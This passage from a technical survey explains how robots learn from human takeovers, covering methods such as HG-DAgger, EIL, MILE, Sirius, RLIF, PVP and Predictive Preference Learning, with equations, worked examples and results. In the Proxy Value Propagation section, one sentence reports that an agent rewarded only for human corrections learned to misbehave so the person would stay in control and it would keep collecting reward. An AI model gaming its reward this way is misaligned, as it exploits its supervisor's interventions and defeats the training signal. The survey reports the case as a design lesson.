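On the real car, using silence made the driving smoother but did not speed up learning. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL and with less help from the supervisor. But its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, and the car wove from side to side, with steering about 60 per cent jerkier than EIL's. EIL's data also included the long smooth stretches when the supervisor did not intervene. The test covered a single corner, with a supervisor told to be as consistent as possible, so the differences in the table are only a rough guide.

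In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how strict the supervisor was. A very strict supervisor spent more effort to get the same improvement, because it rarely let the car make mistakes. When the supervisor was very lenient, it almost never took over, and the car failed to learn.

The test of inconsistency used a car-racing game seen through coarse images. The simulated supervisor was a trained network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger ignores silence, so misread silence can't fully explain why both stalled. Erratic takeovers also change which corrections get into the data, which hurts any method that learns from those corrections.

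### Modelling the decision to take over

EIL needs an engineer to decide how far back the blame goes. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead have the agent learn a model of the person's decision. In their account, people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the difference is worth the effort. If $a_h$ is the action the person would take, the probability of a takeover is

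$$P(g=1 \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\Big).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Formulas of this type are called probit models. $Q$ is again a value, so high is good. $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, meaning the actions they expect from it. They have to rely on this model because they decide before seeing the robot's next action. The number $c$ represents the effort of taking over.

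With $c = 3$, a person who expects the robot to do as well as they would takes over with probability 0.1 per cent at that step. If their own action is better by 3, the probability is 50 per cent, and if it is better by 5, it is 98 per cent. The model also explains why somebody would rush to stop a robot arm swinging towards a glass jar but not a plastic one. The expected movement is the same in both cases, but the loss in value is smaller with the plastic jar.

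The agent knows neither $Q$ nor the mental model. Korkmaz and Bıyık deal with $Q$ by assuming that the person's own choices are noisy but sensible, with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. It follows that

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s),$$

where $\pi_h$ is the person's policy. The value function therefore drops out of the formula, and two policies remain to be learned. One neural network stands in for $\pi_h$ and becomes the robot's new policy $\pi_\theta$. The other learns the mental model, and engineers discard it after training.

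Both networks train on every step. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability of a takeover at step $t$, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \big[g_t \ln p_t + (1-g_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big] - \frac{1-\lambda}{N_h}\sum_{t:\,g_t=1} \ln \pi_\theta(h_t \mid s_t),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$, $N$ steps in all and $N_h$ steps of correction. The second part is ordinary copying. The first rewards correct predictions of when the person has control. At step 60 of the delivery robot's drive, it makes the action that the person expected from the robot less probable under the new policy. At a quiet step it has the opposite effect, though only a slight one if a takeover already looked unlikely.

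MILE therefore learns from steps 0 to 59, but it can't go back and treat the drift as a mistake. The model predicts each decision from the current situation alone, so the fifteen silent steps from step 45 onward count as weak evidence that the driving was acceptable. A high $c$ weakens that evidence further, because the silence may only mean that taking over wasn't worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way, which the model leaves out. They also assume that people predict the robot accurately.

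MILE was compared with five other methods on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. Trained on one batch of takeovers, it did best on the drawer and the button, and tied for best with three methods on the landing and one on the peg. When it trained on the drawer and the peg in repeated rounds of one attempt each, it matched the simulated supervisor's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. These results probably overstate MILE's advantage, because the simulated supervisor used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so MILE was assuming the right model of the supervisor.

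The test with a physical arm avoids that problem because a real person supervised it. The arm had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. Its initial policy, cloned from 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the competing imitation methods hardly improved.

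Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested whether the formula describes people in general, using the same task and ten participants aged 20 to 28. Each participant first watched three runs to see what the robot could do. They took over in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the procedure. MILE predicted the takeovers better than a network trained directly on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. This supports the idea that people weigh expected improvement against effort. It doesn't show that the model gets delays right, and the participants had just watched the robot, which made it unusually easy for them to predict.

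### Leaving out the steps before a takeover

An earlier system, Sirius, uses the timing of takeovers without scoring any action as bad. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort the data into four classes: initial demonstrations, ordinary robot steps, corrections, and the 15 robot steps before each takeover. The policy copies the recorded actions, including the robot's own, but each class $k$ has a weight

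$$w(k) = \frac{P^*(k)}{P(k)},$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of the data in that class and $P^*(k)$ is the share it should have in training. Corrections get a share of one half. Demonstrations keep their natural share, the steps before a takeover get none, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest.

Liu and colleagues' weighting, applied to the delivery robot's 72 recorded steps without demonstrations, gives the 12 corrections a weight of 3 each, the 45 steps before the drift 0.8 each, and the 15 drifting steps 0. The zero-weight steps match the drift by luck. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react, which was 15 steps for their arm but would be 20 for the delivery robot.

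| Steps | Driving | HG-DAgger | EIL, blaming the last fifth | Sirius, leaving out 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–44 | Robot, good | Ignores | Labels good enough | Copies, weight 0.8 |
| 45–47 | Robot, drifting | Ignores | Labels good enough | Leaves out |
| 48–59 | Robot, drifting | Ignores | Labels bad | Leaves out |
| 60–71 | Supervisor | Copies | Copies | Copies, weight 3 |

A wrong guess about reaction time harms Sirius less than EIL. If the guess is five steps too long, Sirius loses five ordinary examples, whereas EIL would learn that five good actions were bad. But Sirius doesn't penalize drifting. It stops the robot from imitating its own mistake and relies on similar states elsewhere in the data for a better action.

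Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They began with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and then ran three rounds. In each round, the robot worked under supervision until the operator had supplied a third as many steps as the demonstrations contained, while a new policy trained on previously collected data. The operator made sure every job succeeded. After the third round, the robot succeeded without help more often with Sirius than with any of the other methods on all four tasks. Sirius beat the best earlier method by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real arm, where the team tested one training run per method in 32 attempts at each task. The share of steps that needed the operator also fell from round to round, and faster than with Intervention Weighted Regression, an earlier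 method that already gave corrections half the weight but treated all other steps alike.

Restoring the normal weight of the steps before takeovers lowered success in both simulated tasks, so those steps do seem worse than the robot's other steps. To save storage, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only 500 runs out of more than 3,000 in one task and more than 1,600 in the other, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policies were at least as good as policies trained on everything, and they learned about twice as fast. None of the four other rules for discarding runs produced this result. Silence may be good evidence that a run was fine, but many similar runs without takeovers add little to what the policy already does.

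All the takeovers for each task came from one operator, so the two-second delay may not suit other operators. Later work has kept the weighting but changed the details. *DexHiL* (2026) gives extra weight to corrections when training a large model that controls a robot hand from images and language. *ARMADA* (2025), whose robot can also rewind after a failure, reduced the share of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher level. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights each short sequence of actions by how much closer it brings the robot to success, so the weight no longer depends on when somebody took over.

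Liu and colleagues also converted their classes into rewards: 0.25 for a correction, −0.25 for a step shortly before a takeover, 1 for completing the task and 0 for anything else. A reinforcement learning method trained on these rewards did worse than Sirius on the same recorded data. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method had trouble learning values because the operator made sure that every recorded run succeeded.

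## Takeovers as the only reward

Reinforcement learning has more to work with than Liu and colleagues' fixed recordings if the robot keeps driving while it trains. It then passes through similar states many times, and only some of those runs end in a takeover. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use this contrast to train a policy with no other reward. (The name stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback.)

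RLIF's motivating example is a safety driver who prevents a crash by slamming on the brakes. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF therefore ignores how good the correction was and treats the takeover only as a sign that something had already gone wrong.

### How one penalty reaches earlier steps

The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the supervisor takes over at step } t+1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

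All steps go into the training data, including the ones the supervisor drove. In the delivery robot's record, step 59 gets a reward of −1 and the other 71 steps get 0. The zeros for the drifting steps don't count as approval, because reinforcement learning evaluates an action by all the rewards that follow it, and the −1 follows these steps.

The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, which means that it can evaluate its present policy using steps that an older policy or a person drove. Luo and colleagues use an existing algorithm, RLPD, which trains its critic with temporal-difference updates. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, each update moves the estimate for a recorded step towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

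$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a)\big].$$

Initially the critic learns only that step 59 was bad. Later updates lower the value of step 58 because it led to step 59, then the value of step 57, and so on. With a discount of 0.9 and no second takeover, the return from step $t$ is $-0.9^{59-t}$:

| Step | What the robot is doing | Return from that step |
|---|---|---|
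| 59 | Drifting, just before the takeover | −1.00 |
| 54 | Drifting | −0.59 |
| 45 | Starting to drift | −0.23 |
| 44 | Driving faultlessly | −0.21 |
| 30 | Driving faultlessly | −0.05 |

A single run can't show where the mistake began. Steps 44 and 45 get nearly the same blame, differing only because of the discount. With the discount of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, the return is −0.86 from step 44 and still −0.55 from step 0.

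More runs let the critic distinguish the effects of the two actions. Suppose that in nine other runs the robot reaches the same state at step 44 and takes the same action, but then steers straight at step 45 and passes the cart without a takeover. Over the ten runs, the action at step 44 has an average return of about −0.02, while drifting at step 45 still has −0.23. As the policy becomes less likely to drift at step 45, the penalty on the action at step 44 disappears, even when the critic trains on the old recording, because the update uses the action the current policy would take at step 45 instead of the recorded one. The robot must try something other than drifting at step 45, because otherwise the critic has no evidence that the action at step 44 was harmless.

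In RLIF, the discount determines how quickly blame fades over earlier steps, whereas EIL blames a fixed window of steps. If the supervisor reacts half a second later, the penalty comes five steps later and the blame for the start of the drift shrinks by about 40 per cent, but none of the drifting steps is labelled as good.

Luo and colleagues tested the principle on a six-by-six grid, where they could compute values exactly. A simulated supervisor stepped in when the agent chose badly on its way from one corner to the opposite one. After 20 rounds of five runs each, the agent's policy matched the optimal policy along the route. Its values still differed from those under the true reward, which it never received.

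A real robot can take a long time to learn which earlier actions led to a takeover. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by penalising the last three steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. On a peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes with these penalties and 92 per cent after 30 minutes without them. The system also copies the corrections and gets a reward of 10 for success, so the result shows that takeover penalties can speed up training, but not that they are enough by themselves.

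### A good judge who drives badly

RLIF depends on takeovers being more likely when the robot acts badly. To make this precise, Luo and colleagues separate how the supervisor drives from how they judge. The supervisor drives according to a policy $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, but judges actions by the value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may be much better. For example, somebody may see that a robot arm is about to miss a hole even though they couldn't guide the peg in themselves. The simulated supervisors in the experiments followed this rule:

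$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The margin $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor objects. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot's average penalty is 0.95 for a bad action and 0.05 for an acceptable one. The robot therefore still does best by acting well, as it does for any $\beta$ above one half. The rule allows for random slips but not for a supervisor who always misses the same kind of mistake.

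Operators also time their takeovers less regularly than the rule implies. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, or 33 steps for the delivery robot.

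RLIF can in principle outperform a weak supervisor because its reward never compares the robot's action with the correction. If the robot finds a better way around the cart than the supervisor would have taken, and the supervisor recognises that it is fine, the robot loses no reward. Copying the supervisor would pull it back towards the supervisor's route. But the reward doesn't force the robot to improve on the supervisor. Under the rule above, a robot that drove exactly like a poor supervisor would also avoid all but the random takeovers, because both sides of the comparison would be the same.

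### The bound against DAgger

Luo and colleagues also bound how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy. Let $V^*$, $V_{\text{ref}}$ and $V_{\text{exp}}$ be the expected true returns of the best policy, the reference policy and the supervisor's policy. If $\tilde\pi$ is a policy that does as well as possible on the takeover reward, then

$$V^* - V_{\tilde\pi} \le \min\big(V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\; V^*-V_{\text{exp}}\big) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

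Here $\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which $\tilde\pi$ differs from the reference policy or from the supervisor, whichever share is larger. Each such step can lose up to $\delta$ without prompting a takeover, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. DAgger's corresponding bound has $V^*-V_{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum, because DAgger has no access to the supervisor's better judgement.

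Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the last term is 5. If the best policy has value 80, the reference policy 78 and the supervisor's driving 73, RLIF falls short of the best policy by at most 7 and DAgger by at most 12.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but their proof doesn't fully support this, because a lower ceiling on the shortfall doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall. The DAgger bound also describes a policy that maximises the takeover reward under a supervisor who judges by their own driving, whereas DAgger trains a policy to copy corrections.

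The theorem also doesn't cover supervisors who are excellent judges of driving but terrible drivers, for whom RLIF seems most useful. In the proof, the supervisor compares the robot's action with the reference policy's action, and the supervisor's own driving has to pass the same test. Their driving can then be worse than the reference by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example. The case for learning from supervisors who drive worse than that rests on experiments.

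### Strong and weak supervisors in simulation

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They trained supervisors of varying skill and gave them a separate value function for judging the robot. All methods started from the same 10 to 50 expert recordings per task, then trained for 100 rounds of five runs. The pen scores are success percentages, and the walker and hopper scores use a scale where 100 is expert performance.

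| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak supervisors, RLIF far outperformed both the supervisor and HG-DAgger. The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from the walker, which scored only 19 when the weak supervisor took over at random. With a strong supervisor, HG-DAgger could match RLIF by copying the supervisor's actions. It scored 113 on the walker when random takeovers covered 85 per cent of the steps.

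The hopper result is harder to interpret, because the hopper reached 75 even when a weak supervisor took over at random. Something other than timing must have helped, probably the expert recordings. RLIF stores them with a reward of 0, while random takeovers keep penalising the robot's own steps, which would push the policy towards the recorded behaviour. HG-DAgger had the same recordings, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the experiment doesn't show how much a robot could learn from a weak supervisor's timing without them.

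Luo and colleagues then made the supervisor's judgement worse by taking its value function from poorer policies. With the weak driver on the walker task, the score fell from 103 to 67 when the policy was mediocre, and to 34 when it was very poor. With a strong driver and the same very poor value function, the walker still scored 79, though results varied widely between runs. The learning algorithm also matters. On the hopper task, a baseline that used value-based takeovers but a different reinforcement learning algorithm, IQL, averaged 27, against 109 for RLIF.

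### RLIF on a real arm

In the real-robot tests, a person decided when to take over and did so by touching a 3D mouse. The arm worked from camera images and began with five imperfect recordings. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets, it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. In another task, it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

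These results show that a real person's timing can be good enough, at least for an experienced operator and five-second tasks. RLIF did worse in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), where it failed to learn two simulated tasks from four people within the allotted steps. RLIF's reward also doesn't depend on finishing the task, and Pronovost and colleagues' lander showed that avoiding stops can be a different skill from landing. In GAINS, Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty of 1 before a takeover but add a reward of 10 for success. They also have the critic learn the range of possible returns, because inconsistent takeovers can give the same action very different outcomes. GAINS had a 22 per cent higher success rate than RLIF.

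### Proxy Value Propagation

RLIF uses the corrections as ordinary driving data, but a supervisor who drives well also shows the robot what to do. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both the correction and the action it replaced. The policy keeps running during a takeover, as in Jiang and colleagues' system, so each step of the correction includes both the person's action $h_t$ and the robot's rejected action $a^n_t$.

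A temporal-difference update needs the state that follows an action. When a person takes over, the state that would have followed the agent's rejected action is unknown, so the person's action can be given a reward of 1, but the rejected action can't be given a reward of −1. When Peng and colleagues used only the positive reward, the agent learned to misbehave so that the person would stay in control and it would keep collecting the reward.

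Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) avoids this by labelling values instead of rewards. It fits the critic to +1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one:

$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}_{g_t=1}\Big[(Q(s_t,h_t)-1)^2 + (Q(s_t,a^n_t)+1)^2\Big].$$

It then spreads these values with ordinary temporal-difference updates in which the reward is always zero:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big)^2\Big].$$

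The second loss applies to every step, whether the human or the agent was in control. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

The targets stop the two values from growing without limit. If $Q_h$ and $Q_n$ are the two values, the first loss expands to $2(Q_n - Q_h) + Q_h^2 + Q_n^2 + 2$. The first term pushes the values apart, and the squares limit how large they get. People using a game controller, for example, tend to push the stick as far as it goes. Without a limit, training keeps raising the value of these extreme actions, and the robot quickly learns to imitate them. In the CARLA driving simulator, replacing PVP's loss with one that lacked the squares lowered the success rate from 73 to 27 per cent.

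For the delivery robot, each of the twelve steps from 60 to 71 gets two labels. At step 60, steering left has a target of 1 and driving on has a target of −1. Steps 0 to 59 get no labels, and their values come only from the steps that follow. With a discount of 0.9, step 59 has 0.9 times the value of the best action at step 60, and step 45 has about 0.21 times that value.

PVP can therefore come to accept the drift once the robot has learned to escape the trouble it causes. For continuous controls such as steering, the algorithm uses the current policy's action in place of the maximum. While that policy would still drive on at step 60, step 59 is worth −0.9. Once the policy has learned to steer left at step 60, step 59 is worth +0.9, even though it leads straight into trouble. The result resembles the policy in Spencer and colleagues' example that always turned left and then copied the rescue.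 With RLIF, the penalty for step 59 stays in the data however well the robot has learned to escape.

Labels on ordinary good driving reduce this problem, because they give the robot other high-valued routes. Peng and colleagues advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two runs, which provides such labels. They also draw half of each training batch from steps the person drove. Without this balance, the robot's own data crowded out the few seconds of acceleration at the start of a drive, and the robot sometimes lost the ability to set off.

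### Five people and four games

Five students with driving licences supervised agents in three driving environments, including the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and in a game about navigating rooms. The agents never received the games' own rewards. The table gives results for MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles. People corrected the car with a keyboard, and the tests used unfamiliar roads. HACO is an earlier takeover method from the same group, and TD3 is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that could use the simulator's reward.

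| Method | All training steps | Steps from the person | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the simulator's reward | 1,000,000 | – | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 5% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 45,000 | 35,800 | 47% |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 14% |
| PVP without temporal-difference updates | 40,500 | 13,500 | 22% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |

PVP needed less human driving than any of the established takeover methods and performed much better than all of them. Its temporal-difference updates clearly helped in practice, whatever the theoretical problem with the drift. Removing them lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from spreading the labels to other states. Adding the simulator's reward lowered the success rate to 76 per cent, perhaps because that reward didn't match what the participants wanted.

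In *Grand Theft Auto V*, PVP learned its driving task in 16 minutes, and a person supplied 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. Participants also rated it less stressful to supervise than the other takeover methods, partly because its policy has no randomness, so the car didn't twitch unpredictably. A version with a random policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of CARLA tests.

The exact margins are uncertain because Peng and colleagues reported the best version of each agent saved during training, which raises every method's score. They also repeated the competing takeover methods fewer times, since people's time was limited. Still, a lead of 39 percentage points over the next best method is unlikely to be luck.

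### Fifteen minutes with a delivery robot

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) applies the method to physical robots under the name PVP4Real. It adds a behaviour cloning term, so the policy learns both to choose high-valued actions and to give high probability to the person's corrections. Peng, Liu and Zhou trained a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics and a four-legged Unitree Go2 from scratch. Each training session had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes.

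The delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor using colour and depth images. Both robots also learned to follow a person, using the position of a box that a separate program drew around the person in the camera image. For comparison, the researchers cloned a policy from about 2,000 steps of human driving. They ran 20 trials of each test on the delivery robot:

| Test on the delivery robot | Cloning | PVP4Real |
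|---|---|---|
| Drive down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for somebody who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Follow a person walking straight | 100% | 100% |
| Follow a left curve | 60% | 80% |
| Follow a right curve | 60% | 100% |
| Stop when the person stops | 45% | 85% |

The four-legged robot trained with PVP4Real passed every person-following test, including a sharp turn that nobody had shown it. The cloned policy failed that turn every time. The cloned robots had seen few examples of losing sight of the person, whereas the supervisor of the PVP4Real robots could correct them when it happened.

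The experiment shows that a robot can learn useful driving from a few minutes of takeovers, even with raw camera images. It doesn't show how much the value labels contributed, because the team didn't test HG-DAgger, which also collects corrections in the robot's own difficult states, on the physical robots. In simulation, PVP4Real completed the driving task more often than EIL and HACO, and it needed less help than the original PVP. The supervisor in simulation was a program that took over whenever its own probability of choosing the agent's action was below 5 per cent. It therefore corrected the agent for driving differently from itself, even when the agent's action was just as good.

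### What the supervisor has to do well

Both approaches need somebody to watch the robot. With RLIF, a mistake that nobody notices has the same zero reward as perfect driving. PVP doesn't label the missed mistake as good, but it doesn't label it as bad either. Peng and colleagues bound the average rate of unwanted actions during supervised driving by

$$\kappa + \epsilon_h\psi,$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the supervisor lets a bad action through, $\epsilon_h$ is their own error rate at the controls, and $\psi$ is the share of steps at which they take over. If these are 1 per cent, 2 per cent and 40 per cent, at most 1.8 per cent of actions are unwanted. The bound covers what happens while the person is supervising and says nothing about how the robot drives alone afterwards.

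Mistakes in timing affect the two methods differently. A needless takeover gives an RLIF robot one undeserved penalty, however long the person then keeps control. PVP, however, adds labels for as long as the takeover lasts. Tang and Zhi found that operators often keep control after the robot has recovered, and by then the robot may be proposing the same action as the person. That action gets targets of both +1 and −1, and the value that fits them best is 0, so PVP undervalues good driving.

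PVP depends much more than RLIF on the quality of the correction. PVP gives the person's action the highest label, and PVP4Real also copies that action, assuming it is optimal. RLIF needs the supervisor to get the robot out of trouble, but they can do it clumsily. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor always swerves too hard around parked carts. PVP teaches the robot to swerve too hard as well, while RLIF can teach it to pass smoothly if the robot tries this and the supervisor recognises it as good driving and doesn't intervene.

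## Extending a correction to steps the agent never took

A successful takeover leaves a gap in the training data. Once the delivery robot's supervisor steers left at step 60, the robot no longer heads toward the cart, so nobody shows it what to do when it is closer and still pointing at the cart. It may well end up in that position on a later drive when the supervisor is slower. The cloned Super Mario player got stuck against obstacles for a similar reason.

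In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend a correction to the next few states by assuming that the person would have preferred it there too, had the agent carried on. Suppose the person replaces the agent's action $a_n$ with $a_h$ in state $s$, and $\tilde s_1, \tilde s_2, \dots$ are the states the agent would have reached by continuing. They assume that the person prefers $a_h$ to $a_n$ in each of the states $\tilde s_1$ to $\tilde s_L$, where $L$ is called the preference horizon.

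Nobody observes whether this assumption is true, because the agent didn't visit those states and the person gave no opinion about them. But the assumption is only that steering left would have been better than driving on, which can be true even if braking would have been better than either.

### Sixty preference pairs from one takeover

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) uses a forecast for two purposes. One is to help the supervisor decide when to take over. Every ten steps, or once a second in the driving simulator, a program predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action for the next ten steps. The screen shows the path as a row of dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision. The supervisor takes over if they don't like where the dots lead, and doesn't have to predict the path themselves.

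The dots are a crude forecast, because a real policy would adjust its steering during that second. Cai and colleagues usually make the forecast by running a copy of the simulator ahead. They also tried a simple formula that predicts the car's own motion and treats all other traffic as stationary.

The other purpose is to produce training data. At each step $t$ while the person is driving, PPL does the following:

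1. It stores the person's action $a_h$ with the state $s_t$ as an example to copy.
2. It draws the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken in $s_t$.
3. It forecasts the $L$ states that would follow if the agent held $a_n$.
4. It stores a preference for $a_h$ over $a_n$ in $s_t$ and in each of the $L$ forecast states.

With $L = 4$, each step of a correction gives one example to copy and five preference pairs. The delivery robot's supervisor drives for 12 steps, which gives 12 examples and 60 pairs. HG-DAgger would keep only the 12 examples.

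Training minimises the sum of a cloning loss and a preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(a_h \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \ln \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta \ln \pi$ in place of the return, so PPL can train the policy directly without first fitting a reward. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1 in the experiments.

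Suppose that in one forecast state the policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to driving on and 0.1 to steering left, the preferred action. The preference loss is then 0.80. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it only to 0.59, and the policy would have to make steering left several billion times as probable as driving on to lower it to 0.1. The preference loss therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart long after the policy ranks the actions correctly. The cloning loss counteracts this by keeping the policy close to what people did.

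### Where "steer hard left" stops being right

We can use invented measurements for the delivery robot to illustrate how long the assumption can hold. The robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, or 15 centimetres a step, so at step 60 the cart is 1.5 metres ahead. The robot has to move 35 centimetres sideways to clear the cart, and its tightest turn has a radius of 2 metres. If it starts that turn $d$ metres from the cart, it will have moved $2 - \sqrt{4 - d^2}$ metres sideways when it reaches the cart. It needs just under 40 centimetres to stop.

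| Step on the forecast path | Distance to the cart | Sideways movement | Hard left | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.50 m | 68 cm | Clears the cart | Stops in time |
| 62 | 1.20 m | 40 cm | Clears the cart | Stops in time |
| 63 | 1.05 m | 30 cm | Clips the cart | Stops in time |
| 64 | 0.90 m | 21 cm | Clips the cart | Stops in time |
| 67 | 0.45 m | 5 cm | Hits the cart | Stops in time |
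| 68 | 0.30 m | 2 cm | Hits the cart | Hits it more slowly |

From step 63 on, steering hard left no longer avoids the cart. With a horizon of 2, the recommended action in every pair from the start of this takeover avoids the cart. A horizon of 4 adds steps 63 and 64, where steering left may still be better than driving straight into the cart because a glancing blow does less damage. The pairs could therefore be correct comparisons and still teach the robot the wrong action, since they make steering left more probable and none of them includes braking, which would have prevented the collision.

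The comparison can also be wrong. For example, a pedestrian may cross in front of the robot from left to right. A forecast that treats everyone else as stationary predicts a collision, so the supervisor steers left to pass behind them. Half a second later, the pedestrian would have been out of the way, and driving straight would have been better than turning. PPL still applies the preference for turning left to the forecast states as well.

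Pairs from the end of a takeover raise a different problem. The supervisor is still steering left at step 71 and lets go at step 72. With a horizon of 4, the pairs created at step 71 imply that the supervisor would have wanted to keep steering left until step 75. This does no harm if the robot is already proposing the same action as the supervisor by then, because the two terms in the preference loss cancel. Otherwise, the label contradicts the supervisor's decision to let go.

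PPL extends a correction forwards only, so none of the 60 pairs covers steps 45 to 59. The pairs therefore teach the robot more about leaving a collision course than about avoiding one. The forecast may still lead the supervisor to intervene earlier. At step 50 it ends well short of the cart, but an attentive supervisor could see that its dots point towards the cart.

### The bound on the horizon

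Cai and colleagues also prove a bound that describes this trade-off. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Two of these distances matter here:

- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the distance between the states the agent visits when it drives alone and the states in the preference pairs.
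- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how inaccurate the labels are. For each state in the pairs, it compares the stored actions with those the person and the agent would really have chosen in that state, and then averages the distances.

If $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_h$ the person's policy and $\pi_n$ the agent's, then

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(2\delta_{\text{dist}} + \sqrt{\frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{2\beta} + 2\Big(M + \frac{\ln 2}{\beta}\Big)\delta_{\text{pref}}}\,\right).$$

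Here $\epsilon$ is the agent's preference loss minus the loss of the person's own policy. $U$ is the most that a single action can change the expected return if the person drives afterward. $M$ is an upper bound on the difference between the log-probabilities of two actions under either policy.

The proof starts from the fact that the gap in return depends on how much worse the agent's actions are in the states it visits. The preference pairs cover a different set of states, and this mismatch adds the term $2\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In the states the pairs do cover, a low preference loss means the agent acts much like the person, but only to the extent that the labels are accurate. Inaccurate labels add the term with $\delta_{\text{pref}}$.

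A longer horizon includes more of the states the agent is heading for, which should lower $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. But it also applies the correction further from where the person made it, which raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, so the best horizon balances the two effects.

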